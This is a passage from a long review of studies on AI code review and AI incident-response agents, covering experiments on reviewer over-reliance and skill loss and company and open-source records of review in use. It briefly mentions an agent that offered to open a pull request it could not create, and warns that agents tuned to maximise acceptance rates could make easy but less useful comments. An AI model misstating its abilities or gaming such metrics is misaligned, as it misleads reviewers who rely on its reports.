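Adams and colleagues say in a note that experts examined every incident and found none that a human reviewer would have detected. This is relevant evidence, but it is a judgement made in hindsight by Meta, which built the system. Meta could test it by also sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers. Incidents would probably be too rare to compare quickly, but up to 25,000 changes a day pass through RADAR, so a difference in reversals should show up much sooner.

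## Controlled experiments on reviewers and on skill

A benchmark can measure how many defects a review agent misses, but the sign-off rule also requires the miss rate of a person reviewing with the agent's help. That rate depends on how people use the agent's comments. To measure it, researchers have to give two similar groups of people the same code, one group with the comments and one without, and compare the defects they find.

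### Reviewing code that an AI has already reviewed

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, who had programmed for 11.4 years on average. All but one were working as developers, though three had never taken part in code review. They reviewed small programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 problems in 12 programs. Most, such as duplicated code, made the programs harder to maintain. The rest were functional bugs. In one, a number converter used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

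Some developers worked unaided. Others started from a review by ChatGPT Plus (GPT-4) and could keep, edit or delete its comments. To simulate a perfect tool in a third condition, the researchers wrote a comment on every planted problem, had ChatGPT rephrase the comments, and told developers that the whole review was automatic. Each condition had 24 reviews of the same mix of programs.

| | Unaided | With ChatGPT's review | With a complete review |
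|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's own reviews covered 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers had kept those comments and searched the rest of the code as effectively as the unaided group did, they would have found about 71%, assuming that the problems people miss are unrelated to the ones ChatGPT misses. They found 50%, which means they caught roughly a seventh of what ChatGPT had missed, or up to about a fifth if they deleted some of its correct comments. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it is close to the tenth that the hypothetical deferential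 reviewer catches in the sign-off example.

The problems that ChatGPT missed may also have been hard for people to find, which could explain part of the shortfall. But the comments suggest that reviewers' attention did shift. The average review covered about as much code in every condition, but developers who started from ChatGPT's review commented on fewer different lines as a group because they tended to stay near the lines it had flagged. In the Java version of the number converter, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such issues for three reviewers who had ChatGPT's comments. A second approval therefore probably adds less when both reviewers have read the same AI comments.

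The extra issues in the ChatGPT condition were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, other problems found by unaided reviewers 1.8, and other problems raised by ChatGPT 1.6. The developers' agreement was weak, though their ratings rarely differed by two points. Reviewers kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average, but this doesn't prove that they trusted it blindly, because a comment can be valid even if it is trivial, as when ChatGPT suggested adding an explanation to code that was already clear.

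*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) goes further than its data when it summarises the experiment as showing that an AI review is a counterproductive starting point. Reviewers with ChatGPT's comments found as many planted problems as the unaided group, and the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The published regression implies a 95% range for the AI review's effect that runs from halving the odds of finding a planted problem to doubling them. If half of unaided reviewers find a problem, the share of aided reviewers who find it could be anywhere from 33% to 66%.

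GPT-4 is also an old model, and a team with a current agent starts from a better review. The condition with complete reviews gives some idea of the effect, since people keep the correct comments and the final review improves. However, a complete review leaves no planted problem for the reviewer to find alone, so this condition can't show how carefully people would look for what an agent missed if it caught nine problems in ten.

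Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has finished. They did not test that order, but they cite an experiment with 106 participants in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. Reviewers evidently pay less attention to later files even without AI assistance. Copilot finishes so quickly that a team wanting people to read the code first would have to hide Copilot's comments.

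### Whether reviews get faster

Even correct comments take time to read and check. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, both groups with a prepared review took longer on average than the unaided group, although the differences were not statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings.

A randomised trial at Meta found a similar drawback in everyday work. When a reviewer comments on code, Meta's tool writes a patch that makes the requested change. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviews with these patches took over 5% longer than reviews without them, because reviewers were checking the patches. In a second trial, the tool showed the patches to the code's author but collapsed them for reviewers, and the delay disappeared.

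Meta treated the extra time as a fault to remove, though reviewers who check AI-written code are doing what people with automation bias neglect to do. The trials measured time, so their results don't establish whether this checking caught any bad patches. Meta still had good reasons for its decision. Even with its best model, authors applied only about a fifth of the patches, so reviewers would have spent most of this effort on code that nobody used. Reviewers can also read a patch later, once the author has added it to the change.

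By contrast, Kumar, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Intuition to Evidence*, cite an A/B experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant shortened reviews by 23.09% on average, and by 40.13% per line of code. They give no review quality result for it. A reviewer can save time because the assistant has already dealt with the simple faults, or because its comments make a careful reading seem unnecessary, and the two can't be told apart from duration alone. For the sign-off rule, the experiment provides an estimate of the review time saved but not of the share of defects that still escape.

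Kumar and colleagues also report that review time fell 31.8% among 300 engineers. They compared one six-month period with the next, without random assignment. According to their timeline, the review tool was already active throughout the first period, so the comparison can't measure the effect of introducing it. A separate code-generation tool became available at the start of the second period and may have changed what engineers submitted for review.

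### Showing a verdict or showing evidence

How an AI presents its conclusions can change how much people rely on them. Two experiments outside software tested this on questions with known answers, which makes reliance easier to measure than in code review. Rishub Jain worked on both, so they are not fully independent.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, recruited 46 people online to answer questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Some questions tested knowledge or the reading of long texts, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. They adopted the model's suggestion only somewhat more often when it was right (77.0% of the time) than when it was wrong (61.0%).

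People often failed to reject bad suggestions, but the 61% figure sounds worse than the effect on accuracy. On questions that the model got wrong, people who saw its suggestions answered 24.6% correctly and people who didn't answered 19.3% correctly, a difference that was not significant. These questions were so hard that most people would have got them wrong anyway. Some people who adopted a suggestion were right, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes correct. On questions that the model got right, its suggestions raised accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the suggestions made people's answers worse overall.

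Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did find such harm and a way to avoid it. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output. The analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was less accurate than unassisted people.

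Showing people only the quotations and search results, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the one format that significantly improved their accuracy overall. When the AI had judged a sentence correctly, people who saw only this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI had misjudged it, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference too small to count as a benefit. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right but lowered it significantly below the unassisted level when the AI was wrong, and the two effects largely offset each other.

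The benefit did not last into a later round, when participants from the same pool had more practice and unassisted accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence alone no longer significantly improved accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores now reduced accuracy. A format that suits beginners may therefore be wrong for experienced reviewers, and a team that has tested a format once may need to test it again.

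Both groups of researchers also tried using the AI's answer when its confidence was high and sending the other cases to people. In the fact-checking study, this raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 91.3% when the people had the evidence. On the wider set of questions that Xu and colleagues used, the best version raised it from 68.9% to only 69.3%. The AI was much more accurate than the participants there, and its confidence was a poor predictor of its errors. On the transcripts of suspicious behaviour, confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A team that wants to send people only the changes on which an agent has low confidence would first have to check that low confidence predicts the agent's mistakes.

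### Carrying these results over to code

In both experiments, participants answered a question they were given. A code reviewer also has to notice problems that nobody has mentioned, and showing evidence for a comment doesn't help a reviewer who needs to look at a different file. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about errors of commission than about errors of omission.

The participants were also not professional programmers, and they did not have to maintain the results of their decisions or answer to a colleague for them. The reported effects come from cases that were difficult for the AI. The agent may be right more often on a typical pull request, in which case accepting its comments is a better policy on average and reviewers get fewer chances to practise rejecting them.

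Software reviewers can get better evidence than most fact-checkers can. A reviewer can run a test that makes the gift-card code fail, whereas a quotation from a website can be wrong. An incident agent could also show its evidence before naming a cause, so that an engineer could notice gaps like those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-5's investigations. However, reading the evidence would take longer than reading a verdict, and neither experiment measured how much harm that delay would do during an outage.

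Another possible safeguard is to ask people to make their own decision before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. It resembles planning poker and the order of review that Tufano and colleagues recommend. During an incident, the on-call engineer could quickly write down a suspected cause before opening the agent's diagnosis.

### Learning a new library with AI

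Reviewers need skill to judge AI output, and using AI may affect how they acquire that skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at the AI company Anthropic. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once, with or without an AI assistant. More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, although InfoQ (2026) calls them mostly junior. They lacked experience with Trio, not with programming.

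Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In one, they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. In the other, they wrote code to retrieve records and handle missing ones. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible. Afterwards, all participants took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

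The group with AI did worse on the quiz, averaging about 50% against 65% for the group without it, according to The Decoder. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, which is close to the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the AI group scored nearly a quarter lower. Engineer's Codex, a software blog, reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, with the largest difference on debugging questions. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 26 people, and these figures imply a 95% range from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

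The assistant did not save a significant amount of time either. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25. Some participants asked the assistant as many as 15 questions, or spent more than 30% of the available time writing their requests. Participants who delegated all the coding finished somewhat faster but learned less. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them.

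How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The researchers watched every screen recording and identified six styles of use. According to InfoQ, participants who asked conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, about as well as the average person without AI, while those who had the assistant generate their code scored below 40%. But participants chose their own style, and only about four people on average used each one. Those who asked conceptual questions may already have been more curious or better prepared. Researchers would need to assign styles at random to find out whether the style itself helps.

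The groups also differed slightly at the start. In the group without AI, six people got full marks on a short test of related knowledge, compared with three in the AI group, and slightly more people had used a similar library. The AI group, however, was faster at the warm-up task. These differences are too mixed to explain the result with any confidence, but they are another reason for a larger trial.

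### Working code that its author does not understand

Coding agents leave programmers even less code to write than the chat assistant in the Trio experiment did. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the student's code or a restricted chatbot that couldn't see the code and gave only short, generic examples. Both tools used GPT-4.1, so the experiment compares directing an AI with mostly writing the code oneself. It had no group without AI.

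Students with the agent finished the game faster and met more of its requirements, but then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. Half of the questions tested memory, such as which functions the code contained. This is a demanding test for a job in which people can look things up, and it favours anyone who typed the code. The agent group also did worse on questions about what a piece of code was for. The deficit did not persist on questions about how the website would behave if a given piece of code changed, which are the kind a reviewer most needs to answer.

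The students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the restricted chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, which is the opposite of what we would expect if using the agent had simply reduced their understanding of the code. However, they started from more complete code, and Balepur and colleagues report that the advantage reverses once they adjust for how complete each student's first version was. This adjustment is imperfect because nearly everyone with the agent did well on the first version, whereas among chatbot users, mainly the stronger students did. Comparing students with equally complete code therefore tends to compare average agent users with strong chatbot users. The analysis also adjusts for scores on a 12-question background quiz, but the quiz captures only part of a student's ability.

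Reviewers can't judge an author's understanding from the quality of the code. With the agent, students with weak backgrounds produced first versions as accurate as those of stronger students, but understood them less well. If a reviewer asks such an author why the gift-card code checks the balance twice, the author may not be able to answer without asking the agent. Students who pasted the task into the prompt or accepted every edit automatically also tended to understand less, but again the students chose how to work, so these habits may not be the cause.

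### Failing to learn and losing a skill

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones. It argues that controlled studies can measure learning, but not at the scale of real use, and that records of tool use cover that scale but don't measure learning. It does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

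The Trio experiment tested, over less than an hour, whether AI gets in the way of learning something new. Balepur and colleagues tested whether people understand code they have just produced. Neither tested whether experienced engineers lose a skill they already have, the decline Bainbridge described in plant operators. Shen and Tamkin cite studies of other kinds of work in which people performed better with AI but did not keep the improvement when they worked alone. This shows that the AI taught them little. The results would be evidence of lost skill only if people had ended up worse than before they used AI.

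In the fact-checking experiments, unassisted accuracy rose between rounds, although many people in the pool had probably used the AI fact-checker in the meantime. This is a small counterexample to the idea that occasional use of AI always prevents people from improving with practice. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to long-term use, and weaker participants may have been less likely to return.

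None of these trials tested skill at handling incidents. The debugging questions about Trio come closest, but participants answered them without a live system, misleading alerts or customers waiting. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers report stepping through code with a debugger less often when they use AI, but this doesn't show whether they have become worse at it.

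A test of skill loss would have to measure engineers' skill without AI, randomly assign them to months of work with different amounts of AI, and then measure their skill without it again. A trial with 26 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.78 standard deviations, but would need about 175 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a loss of 0.3. Limits on AI use are also hard to enforce. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a restricted chatbot partly because people in groups without AI often use it anyway. A large company that already runs on-call drills could avoid a complete ban by having randomly chosen engineers handle some of their routine incidents unaided, then comparing how all the engineers perform in drills with the incident agent switched off.

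## Records of AI code review in use

Researchers use software teams' records to study what happens to code review when a whole company writes code with AI for months. Controlled experiments can't establish this because they last minutes or hours. The records show who reviewed each pull request, whether the reviewer wrote anything, and whether the author then changed the code.

### A company that set out to double its output

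*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one unnamed company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit how much engineers used them. It shared its data with the researchers but took no part in the analysis.

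Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its goal in the tenth month. To find out how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Simply comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters had been far more productive than other developers even before they adopted AI.

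Suppose a developer submits 20 pull requests in the month before first using AI and 26 in the month after, a rise of 30%. If colleagues whose AI use didn't change went from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%, the estimated gain from AI is about 18% (1.30 divided by 1.10). This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between fast and slow developers and of anything that affects everyone in the same month, such as a holiday.

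By this method, developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. At April 2026 levels of use, the two effects together amounted to a 46% increase. The rest of the doubling came from a company-wide trend that the method can't attribute to AI.

Even the 46% is uncertain. When He and colleagues estimated the effect of adoption as a single average step, they got between 14% and 42%, depending on the statistical method. The two strictest methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not adopted yet, gave 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, and they may be right. But usage surged across the company in early 2026, and the effect of AI can't be fully separated from everything else that changed at the same time.

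Concluding that AI caused the jump in output also requires assuming that, without AI, adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption. But developers chose when to adopt, and one who first tried AI in the same month as joining a project with many small tasks would show the same jump. The association with accumulated use is even weaker evidence, because anyone who submits more code also accumulates more AI-written lines. The comparison group also included some AI use. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the company's two main AI tools, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

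He and colleagues apply this before-and-after comparison mainly to output. They also describe company-wide changes over time in who reviewed the code and how, but without a comparison group.

### Twice as many pull requests per reviewer

The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which is evidence that developers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

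The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. Silent approvals stayed at around half.

Percentages hide how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026, and the published figures imply roughly this breakdown:

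| Human review received | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled, which suggests a fixed capacity for careful review. Nearly all of the extra code went through with an approval without comment or with no human review.

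A reviewer who approves a pull request without commenting may still have read it carefully. An AI reviewer may already have raised the points they would have made, or there may have been nothing to say. Human review also declined partly because the company chose, late in the period, to start sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

Waiting times are consistent with a shortage of reviewers. He and colleagues tracked the time within which nine in ten pull requests were finished (the 90th percentile). For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For those that received a substantive review, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more pull requests skipped substantive review.

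He and colleagues used the company's own labels to compare AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month. After adjusting for size, they found that people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones and wrote around 9% more comments on them. These pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. So reviewers did not scrutinize AI-written code less than other code. Review became thinner across the whole company, where by the end about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label.

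### Why flat revert rates are weak evidence

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning that they undid an earlier change, declined slightly. It might have risen if thinner review had let many more defects through. The merge rate held fairly steady, going from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower or less visible harm.

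The merge rate is a weaker measure than the revert rate, because a company that relaxes its approval rules can merge worse code at the same rate. Reverts at least happen after somebody has noticed a problem. But with about three times as many pull requests, a steady revert rate still means about three times as many reverts, and an on-call engineer's workload depends on the total number of failures.

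An invented example shows how the rate of escaped defects can fall while their total rises. Suppose 5% of pull requests are defective, a substantive review catches half of the defects, a silent approver catches a tenth, and an AI reviewer independently catches half. With the company's mix of reviews in early 2025, about 3.4 defects would escape per 100 pull requests. With the mix in April 2026, only about 2.5 would escape, because AI review had expanded. But there are now 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, so the total more than doubles, from 3.4 to 7.6. A company could reasonably accept this if it also got three times as much useful software, but the lower rate would not help customers who experienced the additional failures.

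Counting reverts also misses many failures, because engineers can repair a fault by writing a new patch or switching off a feature flag instead of reverting the change. AI makes new patches easier to write. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the estimated increase in bug-fix pull requests per developer was 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes might have repaired new AI-written defects or cleared a backlog of old ones. He and his colleagues couldn't tell which, or calculate delivery instability, because they didn't have the company's issue tracker or release records.

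Latent defects need time to appear. The share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so much of the AI-written code had been running for five months or less. For example, a mistake in the shop's gift-card code that affects only cards more than a year old could not have shown up yet.

Reverts don't measure maintainability, since developers seldom undo a working change just because it is hard to understand. If an agent writes a pull request and nobody reviews it, the person who opened it may be the only one who has read the code, and even they may not have. Any difficulty in understanding the code would appear later, perhaps when somebody has to repair it at night.

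In He and colleagues' study, AI-labelled pull requests were about seven percentage points less likely than others to be reverts after the goal was announced. This means that developers used AI less often to write reverts, not that they reverted AI-written changes less often.

### How often developers act on AI comments

By the end of the period, most pull requests at this company received an AI review, but a review's value depends partly on how developers respond to it. Three groups of researchers have measured those responses in open-source projects, each using a different definition of success.

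Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, collected 22,326 comments from 178 projects that had installed one of 16 AI review tools. For 4,486 AI comments from four of the tools and 1,166 human comments from the same projects and periods, they used language models to judge whether later edits addressed at least one of the points raised. The models were about 91% accurate on a hand-labelled sample. Developers addressed 60% of the human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool.

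The worst results came from tools that comment on a whole file, leaving the developer to work out which lines the comments refer to. About 40% of the comments from the most widely used tool contained no specific suggestion. Sun and colleagues chose the tools in January 2025, and most relied on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, so these figures reflect an early stage of the technology.

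*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied newer review agents in 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code, from 300 projects between 2022 and November 2025. It counted suggested replacement code as adopted if the merged code ended up closer to the suggestion than to the original. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones.

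However, AI agents made 88,011 suggestions, while people made 25,673. Multiplying each number by its adoption rate gives about 14,600 adopted AI suggestions and 14,500 adopted human ones. Authors had to read more suggestions from the agents to get a similar number worth adopting, because the agents made five unadopted suggestions for each adopted one, while people made fewer than one. Authors adopted the agents' suggestions about defects no more often than their suggestions about improving working code, so trivial remarks about style don't explain the agents' low adoption rate.

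Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, report much higher numbers. They examined 54,713 comments by three AI agents in 341 projects written in Python, and counted how often a participant marked the discussion as resolved. (They give December 2023 as the latest date for the pull requests, which must be a mistake, since they also chose projects for their activity after December 2024.)

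| Study | What counted as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Later edits dealt with at least one point | 0.9% to 19.2%, by tool | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Merged code moved towards the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody marked the discussion as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% | Not measured |

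Much of the gap between 16.6% and 72.9% probably comes from differing definitions, though the newer agents may also be better. A developer can mark a discussion as resolved with one click, without changing the code, just to clear the comment away. A company that advertises its tool's "acceptance rate" could report very different numbers for the same comments, depending on which of these events it counts.

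Cynthia and colleagues also tested which qualities make a comment more likely to succeed. Comments with ready-made replacement code succeeded 75.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those without. Clarity and relevance made little difference. All the measured qualities together predicted the outcome only slightly better than chance, so a developer's response depends mostly on other factors, perhaps the project, the deadline or the developer's opinion of the tool.

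### Rejected comments and wrong comments

Code authors respond to review comments with limited time and knowledge, and they can accept a wrong comment or reject a correct one, so these rates are not a reliable measure of precision.

Zhong and colleagues read 383 discussions of AI suggestions that code authors had not adopted. In 28.7% of them, the suggestion was wrong or would have broken the code. In another 24.0%, the author fixed the problem in a different way, so the suggestion had identified a real problem even though it counted as not adopted. Authors planned to deal with the suggestion later in about 8% of cases, and in 11.2% they claimed to have fixed the problem, but the researchers found no matching change. In well over a third of the discussions, someone appears to have accepted that the suggestion had merit.

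Cynthia and colleagues found something similar in 470 unresolved discussions. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment and usually acted on it, but nobody had marked the discussion as resolved. In 67, developers called the agent's comment incorrect. In 112, they explained that the code was deliberate. For example, one agent flagged an alert that stayed on the screen until the next page load, which was what the team wanted. Developers with the most experience of a project gave this reason in 29% of their discussions, compared with 17% for others. They may know more about why the code was written that way, or be more attached to their own designs.

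Both samples include only comments that somebody answered. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments in Cynthia and colleagues' data, 1,056 received a reply, and Zhong and colleagues report that about 86% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended with no follow-up. A developer who ignores a comment may have judged it worthless or never read it. That uncertainty matters most for warnings about rare, expensive defects. If an agent warns that two simultaneous purchases can spend the same gift card and the author ignores it, the warning appears in the records the same way as an unwanted remark about spacing.

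People can also adopt a wrong suggestion, and this error of commission counts as a success in all three studies. They accept some human comments to avoid conflict with a colleague, so the 56% to 60% adoption rates for human comments may overstate how often human reviewers are right.

Zhong and colleagues tried to assess how adopted suggestions affected the code. On average, AI suggestions increased its complexity, measured by the number of separate paths through the program, while human suggestions reduced it. The differences were tiny, and more complexity isn't always worse. For example, a good reviewer should ask for a missing check for an expired gift card, even though it adds another path.

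An acceptance rate can't show which problems a review agent missed, because code authors respond only to what it flagged. An agent that commented only on spelling could have a near-perfect acceptance rate and miss every serious bug. If teams chose agents by acceptance rate, or vendors trained agents to maximise it, they could end up with agents whose comments are easier to accept but less useful.

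A team that replaces human reviewers with agents also loses some kinds of comment. Zhong and colleagues classified over 95% of AI comments as reports of defects or ideas for improving the code. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were questions to help them understand it, such as why the author was removing a component. Another 4% to 6% passed on knowledge about the project, and authors adopted about three-quarters of the code suggestions of this kind. Agents made hardly any comments of these two kinds, which serve purposes of review that Bacchelli and Bird found in addition to catching defects.

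### How people review AI-written pull requests

Agents also write pull requests, and in open-source projects they often submit them under their own accounts. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of these and found that 61.4% received no review of any kind. Much of that figure reflects which projects the agents worked in. In projects that also had human-written pull requests for comparison, 28.9% of the AI-written ones and 34.5% of the human-written ones went without review.

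Within those projects, people reviewed about 30% of AI-written pull requests and 31% of human-written ones, either alone or alongside an AI reviewer (calculated from the published counts). But people were the only reviewers for 5.7% of the AI-written pull requests, compared with 16.5% of the human-written ones.

People also used comments differently on AI-written pull requests. There, 26% of human comments were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Some of these instructions, such as telling the agent to fix a failed check, don't require reading the code. When these instructions and other automated commands are excluded, people wrote about 1.4 comments on each AI-written pull request they took part in and 2.4 on each human-written one. But the remaining comments include short remarks such as "done" and "thanks", which may come from human authors replying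 to reviewers, so the real difference in scrutiny could be smaller.

These results seem to conflict with those of He and colleagues, who found slightly more human comments on AI-written code, but the two groups studied different situations. At the company, a developer used AI to produce a pull request and was there to answer for it, whereas in Duma and colleagues' data the agent was the author. Reviewers might reasonably put more effort into a discussion with a colleague, who will remember it, than into one with an agent.

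Talking to an agent can also waste a reviewer's time. Zhong and colleagues found that conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed AI-written code. In one, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it could not create pull requests, and the conversation ran to 16 turns.

Zhong and colleagues also report that 17.5% of conversations about AI-written code led to a related change straight after the reviewer's opening comments, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. This gap may make reviewing an agent's code look much less productive than it is, because two-thirds of the conversations about AI-written code continued past that point. Among those that stopped there, about half led to a change, close to the rate for human-written code.

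Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they were willing to review AI-written code under certain conditions. They wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change that fitted the project, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. If these are missing, the reviewer has to do work that the author would normally do. The shop's reviewer, for example, would have to find out why the gift-card code needs a new database table before judging whether the table is right.

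### Linking a review to a later failure

To measure the harm from unverified output, researchers would need to know which changes failed in use and how thoroughly each was reviewed. He et al. did part of this by checking, for each pull request merged after the company announced its goal, whether the same author opened a bug-fix pull request in the same repository within 7 or 14 days.

Within 7 days, authors did so 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-written pull request than after others. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. The two increases did not differ statistically significantly at 7 or 14 days.

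This check is sensible but not very sensitive. About 45% of pull requests were followed within a week by a bug fix from the same author. Most of these fixes were probably unrelated, but He and colleagues had no record of which files each one touched, so a modest number of repairs to faulty AI-written code would be hard to detect among them. The test also misses repairs by anyone else, including an on-call engineer, and faults that take longer than two weeks to appear. Most importantly, it compares AI-written code with other code rather than reviewed code with unreviewed code, so it can't establish whether the company lost anything by giving up so much human review.

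A simple comparison of reviewed and unreviewed changes would have the same selection problem as Meta's RADAR figures. Teams let low-risk changes skip human review, and reviewers write more comments on changes that worry them. Unreviewed changes could therefore cause fewer incidents than carefully reviewed ones even if every review helped.

Random assignment would solve this, but it would need a large sample. At Meta's rate of about one severe incident in 600 changes, detecting a 50% increase would take about 47,000 changes with human review and another 47,000 without it. The total is nearly half the number of pull requests that He and colleagues collected over 28 months.

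A company that doesn't want to withhold review at random could instead match each change that caused an incident with several others of similar size and predicted risk from the same part of the codebase. It could then compare how many changes in each group had received a substantive review, a silent approval or an AI review alone. This would need far fewer changes than a trial. The comparison would still depend on the company having recorded what made reviewers worry about some changes and not others, and reviewers who approve silently leave no such record.

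## Records of AI incident response in use

An incident usually leaves a better record than a code review. It has an opening time, a closing time and often a postmortem that names the cause, so a team can check an agent's diagnosis against what engineers later found. Several operators have published figures on how their agents perform during incidents. These figures give a fair idea of how often agents diagnose real failures correctly, but they are much weaker evidence that agents shorten incidents.

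### One team at Amazon Web Services

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) reports on 17 weeks of using an incident agent at Amazon Web Services, where D'Antonio and Xie work. Eight engineers took weekly turns on call for a data reporting service. When an alarm or a customer opened a ticket, the agent looked up the runbook, searched the logs and posted a likely cause with recommended actions, but engineers made all the decisions. The median time to the agent's first comment was 36 seconds, and the agent cost about one cent per ticket.

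After eight weeks, D'Antonio and Xie added a second step. When a ticket closed, an agent compared the first assessment with what the engineers had done, treated any difference as a gap in the runbook, and suggested an edit. Engineers could turn the suggestion into a pull request for a colleague to review. A reviewer caught one suggestion that would have sent people to a log file that didn't exist.

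D'Antonio and Xie say that engineers resolved incidents faster. Their weekly figures, added up here for each phase, don't support that.

| | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 9–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's role | First assessment | First assessment and runbook suggestions |
| Tickets from alarms | 68 | 135 |
| Mean days to resolve them | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Lowest and highest weekly mean | 0.7 and 12.9 | 1.0 and 8.8 |
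| Tickets from customers | 9 | 20 |
| Mean days to resolve them | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Runbook edits per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The reported improvement is measured from week 3, the worst week of the study. That week's 11 alarm tickets account for half of all the days that alarm tickets stayed open in the first phase, and almost any series improves when measured from its worst point. The agent was also active from the first week, so there is no earlier period to compare with, and there was no comparison team working without it.

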